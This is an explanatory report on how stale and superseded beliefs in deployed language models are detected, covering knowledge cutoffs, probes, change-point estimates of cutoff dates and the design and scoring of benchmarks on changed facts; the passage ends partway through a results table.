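# Detecting stale and superseded beliefs in deployed language models

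## What makes a model's belief stale

Each large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, has a knowledge cutoff, which is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. People go on using the model for months or years after training, while governments fall, laws lapse and users change their minds. A belief is stale if it was once true or in force and no longer is. Detecting stale beliefs means finding out which of a model's answers and actions depend on them, and whether supplying an update changes everything that depended on the old belief.

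*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, recorded a clear case of a stale belief. For the study, 22 public broadcasters put news questions, including "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of four assistants. Pope Francis had died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but between 28 and 30 May, ChatGPT (asked in Swedish) and Gemini and Copilot (both asked in Dutch) all named Francis. Copilot did so even though its answer also gave the date of his death.

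The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of all responses and listed outdated information among the most common errors. They did not count outdated information separately, so the pope answers are examples and don't show how often such errors occur. The products that gave those answers are also well over a year old. The answers are useful here because several quite different faults could have produced the same wrong name.

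### Where a model's facts come from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts the next token in a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Francis was pope for twelve years. After training on enough documents in which his name follows words like "the current pope is", the model is likely to continue those words with "Francis". The weights contain no entry for "pope" that an engineer could look up and overwrite, and the fact has no date attached. If the training text includes documents from after a new pope takes office, the model can learn both names, often from far more text naming the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, suspect that this extra exposure makes models favor old facts,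 though they tested the idea only indirectly.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it mostly to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, but it can also teach new facts. It also works by changing the weights, so what it teaches can start to go out of date as soon as the fine-tuning ends.

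Everything else reaches the model as text at the time of use. This text, called the context, consists of the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions, documents fetched by a search tool, and notes the product saved from earlier conversations, usually called memories. The context doesn't change the weights. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes the same distinction between the bare model, an architecture plus trained parameters, and the larger system built around it.

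The distinction between a model's weights and the sources it retrieves matters because either can be out of date independently of the other. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Newer weights would not have made that article more recent. In the opposite case, Gemini wrote in a May 2025 response to Radio France as if Donald Trump's return to office were still only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

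### Answer probabilities, activations and probes

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying these along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer, so an evaluator can compare "Francis" with "Leo XIV" even if only one of them ever appears on the screen. Longer answers multiply more numbers below one and so come out lower. Hossain and colleagues correct for this by averaging the logarithms over the answer's n tokens:

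score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The answer with the higher score is the one the model favours.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes, layer by layer, between the input and the next token. Unlike weights, which are fixed after training, they are computed anew for every input. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations. The usual linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the answer to a question had changed since the model's cutoff, then tested them on facts not used in the probes' training.

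The results are reported as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On six models, the probes reached 0.80 to 0.93. Methods that look for error or uncertainty in general scored 0.49 to 0.56, which fits the observation that models can give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks facts, so it doesn't determine the score at which to flag a fact as changed. If very few facts have changed, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

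### What "belief" means

This report uses a behavioural working definition of belief. A model believes a claim to the extent that assuming it takes the claim to be true predicts what it says and does across many different prompts. If a model believes that Francis is pope, for example, that assumption should predict its answer when asked who the pope is, the country it gives as the pope's birthplace, and the name it puts on a letter to the Vatican. A single statement from the model is fairly weak evidence of a belief.

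A model's outdated claim is better described as a belief than as knowledge. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes knowledge as belief that is true and especially well supported, and on that account nobody could know in late May 2025 that Francis was still pope. The paper also argues that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective. Staleness is therefore a fault even when the model reproduces its training text perfectly.

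In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether such patterns exist. They used three settings: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each setting, they gave a model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet. They assumed that one hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all the answers on a case, and that the chance of each decision moves in only one direction as that number rises. They inferred the number from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict the remaining answers.

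For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing a second hidden number did not detectably improve them.

This is decent support for speaking of belief in strong models, but none of the three settings involved a fact that had changed. A model whose weights hold both "Francis" and "Leo XIV" might answer as if it had a different belief for each wording of the question, and the single number could then fail to describe its belief.

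Smolin and Wilder also distinguish the base model from a particular instance of it with its own context, and they found that beliefs shift while a model reasons. "Did Copilot believe that Francis was pope?" can therefore mean either whether the weights favour that claim without any context, or whether the model came to believe it in this conversation, with the retrieved article in its context.

Philosophers have questioned whether terms like "belief" apply to language models. *Talking About Large Language Models* denies that a simple question-answering system has beliefs, properly speaking. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count usefully as a belief, and concedes that models may contain nothing that meets them. A behavioural definition is compatible with both points because it makes no claim about minds or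 internal representations. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise a concern that is harder to avoid. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but suspect that the experiments used to measure them may not give accurate results. A badly chosen prompt can mislead researchers about a pattern of behaviour as easily as about a mental state, which is a good reason to ask in many ways before concluding anything.

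### Facts, norms and instructions

A stale belief is superseded only when a specific later fact, rule or instruction has taken its place. After Pope Francis died, "Francis is pope" was stale, but nobody had replaced him yet, and the right answer was that the office was vacant. The belief was superseded when the cardinals elected Leo.

A factual belief becomes stale when an event in the world changes the fact, whether or not anyone tells the model. Linked facts can change on different days, so each needs its own date. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as leader of Britain's governing Labour Party on a Friday in July 2026 and as prime minister the following Monday (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). Over that weekend, a model that inferred the prime minister from the party leader would have wrongly named Burnham, who had not yet taken office.

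Evaluators call a wrong answer outdated only if it matches an earlier correct answer, since many wrong answers have nothing to do with age. Elbadry and colleagues give an example of each kind from the model Llama-2. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf, the predecessor of the actual governor, Shapiro. When asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it gave a name that doesn't match any recorded coach of the club. The name appears to be made up, though the record could be incomplete.

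Norms concern what is required or accepted. A legal or professional rule is superseded when a body with the authority to do so replaces it, but only from the day the new rule takes effect and within the territory it covers. A model can get any of these conditions wrong. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that some had missed a change of policy and others presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot gives someone in Cardiff the English rule, the answer is for the wrong place, and an evaluator should not count it as stale. Changes in social norms are harder to identify because no authority issues these norms and they have no start date, so the evidence for a change is what people now accept.

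Instructions concern what this user or developer wants now. In the broadcasters' questions, for example, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked the assistants to use NOS sources where possible. Only a later message from someone entitled to send it can supersede that request, whatever happens in the world. If the journalist had then written "use BBC sources instead", the new instruction would have superseded the old one, while "never mind the NOS sources" would have made it stale without replacing it. The evaluator has to decide whose instructions take priority, because a developer's rule may bind the user, and whether a new instruction applies to one reply or permanently. Training cannot supply any of this in advance, so the model has to rely on its context, including any saved memory of what the user wanted last month.

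### Four failures behind one answer

To find out why a model still names Francis as pope, an evaluator first switches off web search and memories, so that the answers come from the weights. The evaluator also asks each question in a new conversation, because a question that mentions Leo XIV would reveal the answer to the next one.

The simplest explanation is a missing update, meaning the model never learned that Leo became pope. This may well explain ChatGPT's answer in 2025, since the question came five weeks after Francis's death, which left very little time to train and release a new model. But ChatGPT cited a page on the website of the Finnish broadcaster Yle for the claim, so an old document may also have contributed. To test for a missing update, evaluators can ask a dated question, "As of June 2025, who is the pope?", in several wordings. If the model keeps naming Francis and the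 probability of "Leo XIV" stays low in all of them, the update is very likely missing, though an untried wording might still elicit the correct answer.

If the model answers "Leo XIV" to the dated question but still answers "Francis" to the undated one, the fault is an older-answer default, which Hossain and colleagues study as parametric temporal conflict. The words "As of June 2025" are a date cue, which here recovers an answer the weights already held. Adding today's date to the prompt may therefore be enough to correct an older-answer default, whereas a missing update can only be corrected by supplying the new fact.

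Failed propagation occurs when a model gives the new fact but doesn't update the facts that depend on it. For example, a model might correctly name Leo XIV as pope but answer "Argentina", the birthplace of his predecessor Francis, when asked in which country the pope was born. Copilot's answer in 2025 had a similar inconsistency, since one short reply said both that Francis had died in April and that he was pope in May. In an early example from *AI, like Jon Snow, knows nothing* (Betteridge, 2023), Microsoft's Bing chatbot correctly named Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, but when asked which cabinet members had gone to public school, it answered about Boris Johnson's cabinet.

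A test must also check that changing one belief leaves unrelated beliefs intact. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tests for this, and for whether the change carries over to the beliefs it entails. For example, a model that has updated its belief about the current pope should still answer "Francis" when asked "Who was pope in 2020?"

The last possibility is that the model states the new fact but still acts on the old one when the task doesn't ask about it. It names Leo XIV when asked who the pope is and may even get his birthplace right, but if asked to "Draft a letter inviting the pope to open our exhibition next spring", it might begin "Dear Pope Francis". Tests of belief depth, which check whether a model reasons with and acts on a fact it has been taught, look for this gap. The distinction from failed propagation is blurred, since writing the letter also takes a small inference.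 In practice, the letter shows which name the model uses when it isn't being asked about the pope, while the birthplace question only asks for another statement about him. The letter result matters more for an assistant that sends letters by itself.

Search can hide a stale belief. A model with search may fetch a current page and correctly answer "Leo XIV" when asked who the pope is, even though its weights still make "Francis" the more likely answer. The model can then give the old name in the next task that doesn't trigger a search.

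## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends

Suppose a model says the current finance minister is someone who left office in March. If its training data end in January, they don't cover the change. If they run to December, the model is probably defaulting to the older answer. When including a date in the prompt doesn't bring out the successor's name, the cutoff helps the evaluator judge whether the model ever learned it.

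Researchers also use the cutoff to label their data. Elbadry and colleagues used a single date for each model to decide which facts had changed since training, and for Llama-3.1-8B they used December 2023. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found that the same model's knowledge of news events fell off in March 2023. If March is more accurate, a fact that changed that summer is wrongly labelled as unchanged since training, and any expected rise in the probe's scores near the cutoff would come around March rather than December.

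### The dates developers state

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives June 2026 for all four of its current Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind's summary sheet, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. The sheet doesn't name those domains.

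Even a precise cutoff date can mean different things. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 ends in July 2025. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists both that date and the company's other date, February 2025, up to which the model's knowledge is supposed to be reliable. Two evaluators who copy different dates will disagree by five months. Copying can also introduce smaller errors. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, Pęzik and colleagues record a stated cutoff of July 2024, while *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, records June.

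Li and colleagues found no stated cutoff for four recent models in Alibaba's Qwen family. In such cases *KoAGE* (2026), a test of newly coined Korean words, uses the month of release instead. A fixed model can't have learned from text written after its release, so this is the latest its knowledge could end. The actual cutoff may be earlier by an unknown amount, so nobody can say what the model had a chance to learn in the period just before release.

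### Dated questions and change points

Pęzik and colleagues measure the cutoff by testing what a model knows of each week's news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story within each day, and had DeepSeek-V3 write about 8,400 candidate questions. They checked every candidate by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week. The answer had to be something nobody could have known before the news broke, so they could use "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" but not "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?", which anyone could answer from a calendar.

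Each model under test answers all the questions and is told to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 then scores every answer against the reference answer, giving 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). A separate pass counts the refusals.

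The last step puts the scores in order of event date and looks for change points, the dates at which the average score shifts. An algorithm called PELT cuts the series into segments and searches for the set of cuts with the lowest total cost. For shifts in an average, the usual cost is

cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of change points)

Every extra cut lowers the first term, because shorter segments fit their scores more closely. The penalty β keeps the algorithm from cutting at every random fluctuation, since it adds a change point only if doing so reduces the squared error by more than β. The user doesn't have to specify the number of change points in advance.

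The table compares the change points that Pęzik and colleagues found with the developer's date and the date each model gave when they asked it. The models they tested are at least a year old now, but the patterns are still instructive.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
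| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | none | Jul 2024 | Jul 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | none | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Jul 2024 |

Grok-4's score averages about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024 and then drops, close to the cutoff its developer gives. GPT-OSS-120B's average score drops from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's falls in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. For models without a stated cutoff, such as DeepSeek-R1, the change point may be the only estimate available. The method can also fail to find a cutoff, as it did for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored so low throughout that there was no drop to detect.

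Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two change points may reflect two phases of training, a thorough one followed by a thinner update. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because eleven models from nine developers have their first change point within the same eight days, 19 to 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. The questions may become harder from that point, or the web text that all the developers use may become thinner. Grok-4 shows no drop that month, so it was at least possible to learn the answers.

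### Why one date can misdescribe a model

Take an invented model and 24 months of questions. The model answers 80% correctly in every month of 2024, 50% from January to August 2025, and 10% from September to December. With accuracies written as fractions and β set at 0.1, the costs are:

| Change points | Squared error | Cost with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| One, at January 2025 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
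| One, at September 2025 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Two, at both dates | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Two change points fit the data much better than one. An evaluator who insists on a single cutoff has to choose between two dates, eight months apart, that fit almost equally well, and a slightly different set of questions could change which date is chosen.

Suppose this model names the predecessor of a minister who took office in April 2025. An evaluator who assumes a January cutoff attributes the error to a missing update, although the model knows half of April's events. If the evaluator assumes a September cutoff instead, they suspect that the model defaults to older answers, although there is an even chance that it never learned the new name. Neither cutoff identifies the cause, so the evaluator has to test that particular fact. The 50% is also an average across topics. The model could know half of the events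 in every field, or it could be up to date on politics and know nothing recent about sport.

Li and colleagues estimated that Qwen3.5-122B's financial knowledge ends in December 2025, then repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of their questions. Only 38% of the new estimates fell within a month of the original, and the middle 90% ranged from February 2025 to January 2026.

### A separate cutoff for each source

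Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, gave an early explanation of why a model's knowledge can lag behind its stated date. They estimate an effective cutoff for each source, meaning the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. For Wikipedia, they took 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of every version through a model and computed its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

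perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is calculated by reversing the sign of the average log probability used earlier to score answers and exponentiating the result, so familiar text gets a low value. For each month, the articles' perplexities are averaged after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

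The curve for Pythia, an open model, was lowest in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. That copy was deliberately included three times. RedPajama's training data contained a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its curve was lowest in mid-2019.

Those training data are public, so Cheng and colleagues could search them for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose new releases contain many old pages. The software developers use to remove repeated documents missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. A version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, without the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 copy, lacked the sharp minimum and had an earlier effective cutoff.

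RedPajama's effective cutoff of mid-2019 means that the model fitted the 2019 version of Wikipedia best, though it may also have learned later facts. Because a model may output whichever version of a fact appeared more often in its training data, the effective cutoff is often more useful for detecting stale beliefs than the date of the model's latest knowledge. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reruns the perplexity method on five further models and also examines models' answers to questions. When asked about 18 recurring facts in three phrasings each, the OLMo-2 models often gave answers that had once been correct but were already out of date at their 2023 cutoff.

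The perplexity method needs the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone can compute this for a model with downloadable weights, but closed models generally return only the text they generate, so Pęzik and colleagues rely on questions and answers instead. Confirming the cause of a gap between the stated and actual cutoffs also requires the training data, which few developers release. Ai2, which makes the open OLMo models, cites medicine as a field where this gap matters, because people there often treat the stated cutoff as a guardrail.

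### What shifts the measured date

People keep writing about an event for months or years, so the most recent events usually have the least coverage when a developer gathers training data. A model's knowledge therefore declines gradually before it ends. To account for this, Li and colleagues measure monthly accuracy on 9,000 four-option questions about financial news and markets, and fit a curve that starts at a high level, slopes down and ends at a low level. They report that the decline for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol starts in November 2025 and ends in June 2026, with the company's stated cutoff of 16 February 2026 in the middle. An evaluator can reasonably expect this model to have been trained on well-covered facts from before November 2025, but not on those from after June 2026. Facts from the months in between need to be checked individually.

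The decline reached its lowest point in June 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, two months after OpenAI's cutoff date. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest point matched the developer's date. The timing also varied by subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements and in August on economic policy, though August was at the limit of what the questions could detect.

A falling score could also mean that the later questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, all released before the events the questions covered. Between the first and last four months of the test, the older models' accuracy fell by about 4 points and Astra's by 50, so difficulty explains very little of Astra's decline. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by 10 points, compared with 4 for the older models, which leaves a much smaller decline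 from which to estimate its cutoff.

Refusals can cause a test to underestimate a model's knowledge. On questions from January to September 2026, Astra chose the right option 53.8% of the time when it had to choose one. When Li and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option, Astra chose it on 96.4% of questions and its accuracy fell to 3.5%, though it was nearly always right when it did answer. Some of the correct forced answers were guesses, but guessing alone would give only 25%. Pęzik and colleagues allow "I don't know" on every question, so some of their change points may reflect a change in how often a model refuses rather than in its knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused almost half the questions in its middle stretch.

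Events that a model can guess have the opposite effect and push the estimated date later. Pęzik and colleagues discuss a question about which of two named players won a tennis semi-final, which a model with no knowledge of the match has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The problem is clearer in *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), which tested whether models could recall the market's direction when given only a month. Jia set each model's cutoff at the last month for which it still readily gave an answer. Three small Llama models never stopped answering, but they were right only 43 to 50% of the time, no better than chance, so Jia reports no cutoff for them.

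For the other twelve models, Jia found cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of those models had official cutoffs, and Jia's estimates were earlier for five of them, by as much as eight months. Li and colleagues found later cutoffs than the official ones for OpenAI's models. The tasks probably account for much of the difference, because picking the right answer out of four is easier than recalling it unaided. Li and colleagues also put the cutoff at the bottom of the decline in accuracy, which gives a later date. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model both studies dated. Jia put its cutoff at October 2024 and Li and colleagues put it at February 2025, but Jia's date is within the range that Li and colleagues got from resampling.

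Test settings also affect the measured cutoff. Changing how randomly the models picked their words moved one of Jia's cutoffs by four months. Several recent services turn on web search by default, and a test that leaves it on measures the search engine's results instead of the model's knowledge.

### Asking the model

A model has no record of its own training, so the cutoff it gives depends on what its training text and fine-tuning examples contained about it. GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, is two years before its scores drop. That date is also OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, so GPT-OSS-120B may have picked it up from old ChatGPT text, though this is a guess. Kimi K2's answer, April 2025, is too late, three months after its last change point.

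A model's stated cutoff isn't independent evidence of where its knowledge ends, even when it matches the developer's date. Llama-3.1-70B gives December 2023, the same date Meta states, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its scores dropped in February and September of that year. Meta may have trained the model to give the official date. They also point out that a model can give a cutoff that is too early and still make up answers about events long after its training ended, so the stated date doesn't predict when the model will decline to answer for lack of knowledge.

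## Building and scoring tests on facts that have changed

An evaluator can use an estimated cutoff to identify which changes a model had a chance to learn. To test whether the model gives outdated answers about those changes, the evaluator also needs questions whose correct answers are known for every date, and a way to distinguish outdated answers from ordinary mistakes.

### From a dated record to a question

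A test item usually starts as a record with a subject, a relation and the successive answers, each with a start and an end date. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, took most of theirs from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. For the subject "Catholic Church" and the relation "pope", the record since 2005 looks like this:

| Answer | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Benedict XVI | 19 Apr 2005 | 28 Feb 2013 |
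| vacant | 28 Feb 2013 | 13 Mar 2013 |
| Francis | 13 Mar 2013 | 21 Apr 2025 |
| vacant | 21 Apr 2025 | 8 May 2025 |
| Leo XIV | 8 May 2025 | present |

The evaluator picks a question date and finds the row that covers it. "As of 1 June 2025, who is the pope?" has the current answer "Leo XIV" and the old answers "Francis" and "Benedict XVI". If the date is 1 June 2020, "Francis" is correct and "Leo XIV" is wrong but not outdated, because Leo comes later in the record. "Who was pope in 2013?" has two correct answers, so a question about a year in which the answer changed needs an exact date.

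A database that lists only people can produce wrong answers for dates when an office was vacant. A program that picks the last person to take office would name Francis as pope on 30 April 2025, nine days after his death. The evaluator has to add the vacancy as a separate answer and accept replies such as "nobody". Zhu and colleagues test something similar with dates outside the record, such as the day before an athlete's career began or a day in 2050, and accept only "Unknown". They looked up the earliest dates by hand because Wikidata's records can be incomplete.

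Some posts have several holders at once, such as San Marino's two heads of state, and the evaluator must decide whether naming one is enough. *ChroKnowledge* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) accepts any answer from a stored set of valid ones, which is simple but gives full credit to a model that knows only one of the two heads of state. A fact can also have no single successor. Vietnam's 2025 reform split some wards between several new ones, so *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asks only which province those wards are now in.

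Aliases affect the scoring. "Robert Prevost" is a correct answer to the question about the pope in June 2025, but a program that looks for the exact text "Leo XIV" would mark it wrong. Park and colleagues collect aliases and also accept near matches. Near matching can accept a wrong answer, since "Leo XIII", the name of a pope who died in 1903, is only a couple of letters away from "Leo XIV". Many recent tests use another language model as the judge, which handles aliases better but also makes mistakes.

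Gaps in a record are harder to notice. Park and colleagues fill missing years with the last known value. In their example, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo is recorded at Manchester United in 2009 and at Real Madrid in 2018, so they fill the years between with Manchester United. Ronaldo had moved to Real Madrid in the summer of 2009. If the database held only those two entries, the test would mark the correct answer wrong for all eight years between them. Zhu and colleagues found Wikidata's entries for players on loan so muddled that they used a sports statistics site instead, and they updated other records by hand up to the end of 2024.

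Questions about who holds a post can also fail to detect stale knowledge when someone returns to that post. Donald Trump was US president from 2017 to 2021 and took office again in January 2025. A model trained in 2019 and asked in 2026 who is president would be right by accident, so its answer wouldn't show whether its knowledge is stale. When Zhu and colleagues use an event to indicate a date, they leave out events that happened more than once, since "when Donald Trump was president" describes two periods.

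### What successive tests added

Two early tests, TempLAMA and TimeQA, were built from Wikidata records. TempLAMA pairs fill-in-the-blank statements with a year, and TimeQA has about 20,000 full questions in each of its versions, with the time stated in the question. StreamingQA tests a model at four successive points in time. RealTimeQA and FreshQA replaced the fixed test with one that maintainers keep updating. FreshQA has 600 questions written by people. These tests let researchers measure whether a model's knowledge was up to date. But TimeQA, for example, scores an answer only as right or wrong, so a model that names the previous office holder gets the same score as one that invents a name.

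In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) stored the old answer next to the new one. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from February to August 2023 and gave GPT-3.5 the old and new versions of each edited passage. GPT-3.5 decided whether the edit changed a fact and, if so, wrote one question with two answers, both chosen from the names and numbers in the passages. The researchers then removed answers that the text didn't support. The test, EvolvingQA, has 23,283 questions with an outdated and an updated answer, 49,504 on passages that stayed the same, and about 198,000 on new information. They used it to study continued training.

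However, a Wikipedia edit doesn't always reflect a change in the world. One example in Kim and colleagues' prompt is an edit saying that Alaska would be the 17th largest country if it were independent, instead of the 16th. Alaska's area hadn't changed, so the edit probably corrected a ranking that was never true. A model that outputs "16th" would then have learned an error rather than held a stale belief. The prompt's other example, Azerbaijan's fall from 88th to 91st in the Human Development Index, is a real change, but it happened when the new index came out, regardless of when an editor updated the article.

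Park and colleagues built ChroKnowBench to compare changed facts with facts that could have changed but did not. Their general set covers relations such as "position held" and "member of sports team" from 2010 to 2023, with 8,330 changed facts and 8,302 unchanged ones. They add 7,345 of each from a medical terminology database and 3,142 of each from US federal regulations. A further 27,373 items from mathematics and common sense can't change. For a question about which club a footballer plays for, a player who stayed at one club throughout is a much better control than one of these items, because a model can know that a triangle has three sides and still know little about football.

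Asking about every year in turn also shows how a model's errors are spread over time. Park and colleagues label a fact "Cut-off" if the model is right on one side of some year and wrong on the other, and "Partial Known" if its errors are scattered. One model placed the footballer Nana Akwasi Asare at FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012 but at FC Groningen in 2011. Missing a transfer can't explain the 2011 error, since the model was right about 2012. The test has controls, but it doesn't give an outdated-answer rate because its scoring doesn't separate answers that were once correct from other wrong answers.

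Zhu and colleagues designed EvolveBench to test separate abilities, because a model can have learned a fact and still fail a question about it. The benchmark has five parts, with two tasks each. The table gives one task from each part and the percentage of exact matches for two of the 15 models they tested, which are now old.

| Part | Example task | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Recall the answer on a given date | 72 | 33 |
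| Awareness | Answer about the present with an outdated paragraph in the prompt | 62 | 24 |
| Trustworthiness | Reply "Unknown" when the date is in 2050 | 99 | 98 |
| Understanding | Work out a date from "when George W. Bush was president" | 75 | 28 |
| Reasoning | Say who held a post a given number of days later | 45 | 16 |

Qwen's 98% on the trustworthiness task means little without the recall score, because a program that replied "Unknown" to everything would score 100%. The reasoning task tests arithmetic as well as knowledge, and GPT-4o's score rose from 45% to 60% when the interval was given in years instead of days. A wrong answer to "who held the post 2,130 days later?" is therefore weak evidence of a stale belief.

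The awareness tasks show that text in the prompt can lead a model to give an outdated answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. GPT-4o answered 71% of questions about the present correctly without any added text, and 62% with a paragraph about a former holder. Accuracy fell further when questions about the past came with a paragraph about the present holder. Phi-4 dropped from 48% to 10%, and 78% of its answers came from the paragraph. Recall also varies widely by subject. Across the models Zhu and colleagues compared, it averaged 80% for heads of state but only 43% for athletes and 26% for organisations, so a test that asks only about presidents and prime ministers will make a model look more current than it is.

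### Four outcomes and a control

To separate outdated answers from other failures, the evaluator sorts the answers to N changed facts into four groups. C answers match the current fact, O match an earlier correct one, E are wrong in some other way, and A are abstentions, such as "I don't know". Every answer belongs to exactly one group:

current rate = C / N

outdated-answer rate = O / N

other-error rate = E / N

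abstention rate = A / N

C + O + E + A = N

The evaluator also asks about M unchanged controls and counts the wrong answers, W:

control error rate = W / M

Other divisions are possible, and Elbadry and colleagues use five answer categories. Under any scheme, the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether an answer from two or three changes ago counts as outdated. If only the immediate predecessor counts, "Benedict XVI" is scored as an ordinary error in 2026.

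Consider two invented models, each of which answers questions about 100 changed facts and 100 controls.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 60% |
| Outdated | 32% | 6% |
| Other error | 4% | 24% |
| Abstention | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong on controls | 6% | 26% |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank Models A and B equally. But Model A gets 36% of the changed facts and only 6% of the controls wrong, so most of its errors involve change. Model B gets 30% of the changed facts and 26% of the controls wrong, so it is generally unreliable and its errors have little to do with outdated knowledge. Correcting every outdated answer would raise Model A's accuracy to 92% but Model B's only to 66%.

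On a test of 100 questions, an outdated-answer rate of 32% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 41%. A guess can also match an old answer by chance. This problem is worst for yes-or-no questions whose answers have changed, because every wrong guess then counts as outdated. Abstentions can also hide stale beliefs. GPT-6 Astra declined 96% of Li and colleagues' questions when it was allowed to, so it would have a very low outdated-answer rate on such a test whatever its weights contained. It helps to run the test both with and without "I don't know" as an option.

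### Choosing the current answer and writing the old one

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, applied most of this scheme to technical and medical facts. They collected dated announcements from Amazon's cloud service AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and disease outbreak reports from the World Health Organization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet grouped passages about the same detail, such as a device's storage limit, and wrote questions about the details that had changed. Their test, evolveQA, has up to 922 questions. Each model's reference answers come only from documents published before its stated cutoff, so a model never loses marks for missing something published later.

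Each question came in a free-answer version and a multiple-choice version. For free answers, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reply was current, outdated or otherwise incorrect, and it agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. Across 12 models and three subject areas, the current answer rate was 12 to 51% when models wrote their own answers and 53 to 76% when they chose from a list. Outdated free answers made up between 23 and 55% of the total. These are four of the models on the AWS questions:

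| Model | Free: current | Free: outdated | Free: other error | Multiple choice: current | Controls, free: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 43% | 27% | 60% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 27% | 50% | 23% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 43% | 43% | 62% | 20% |
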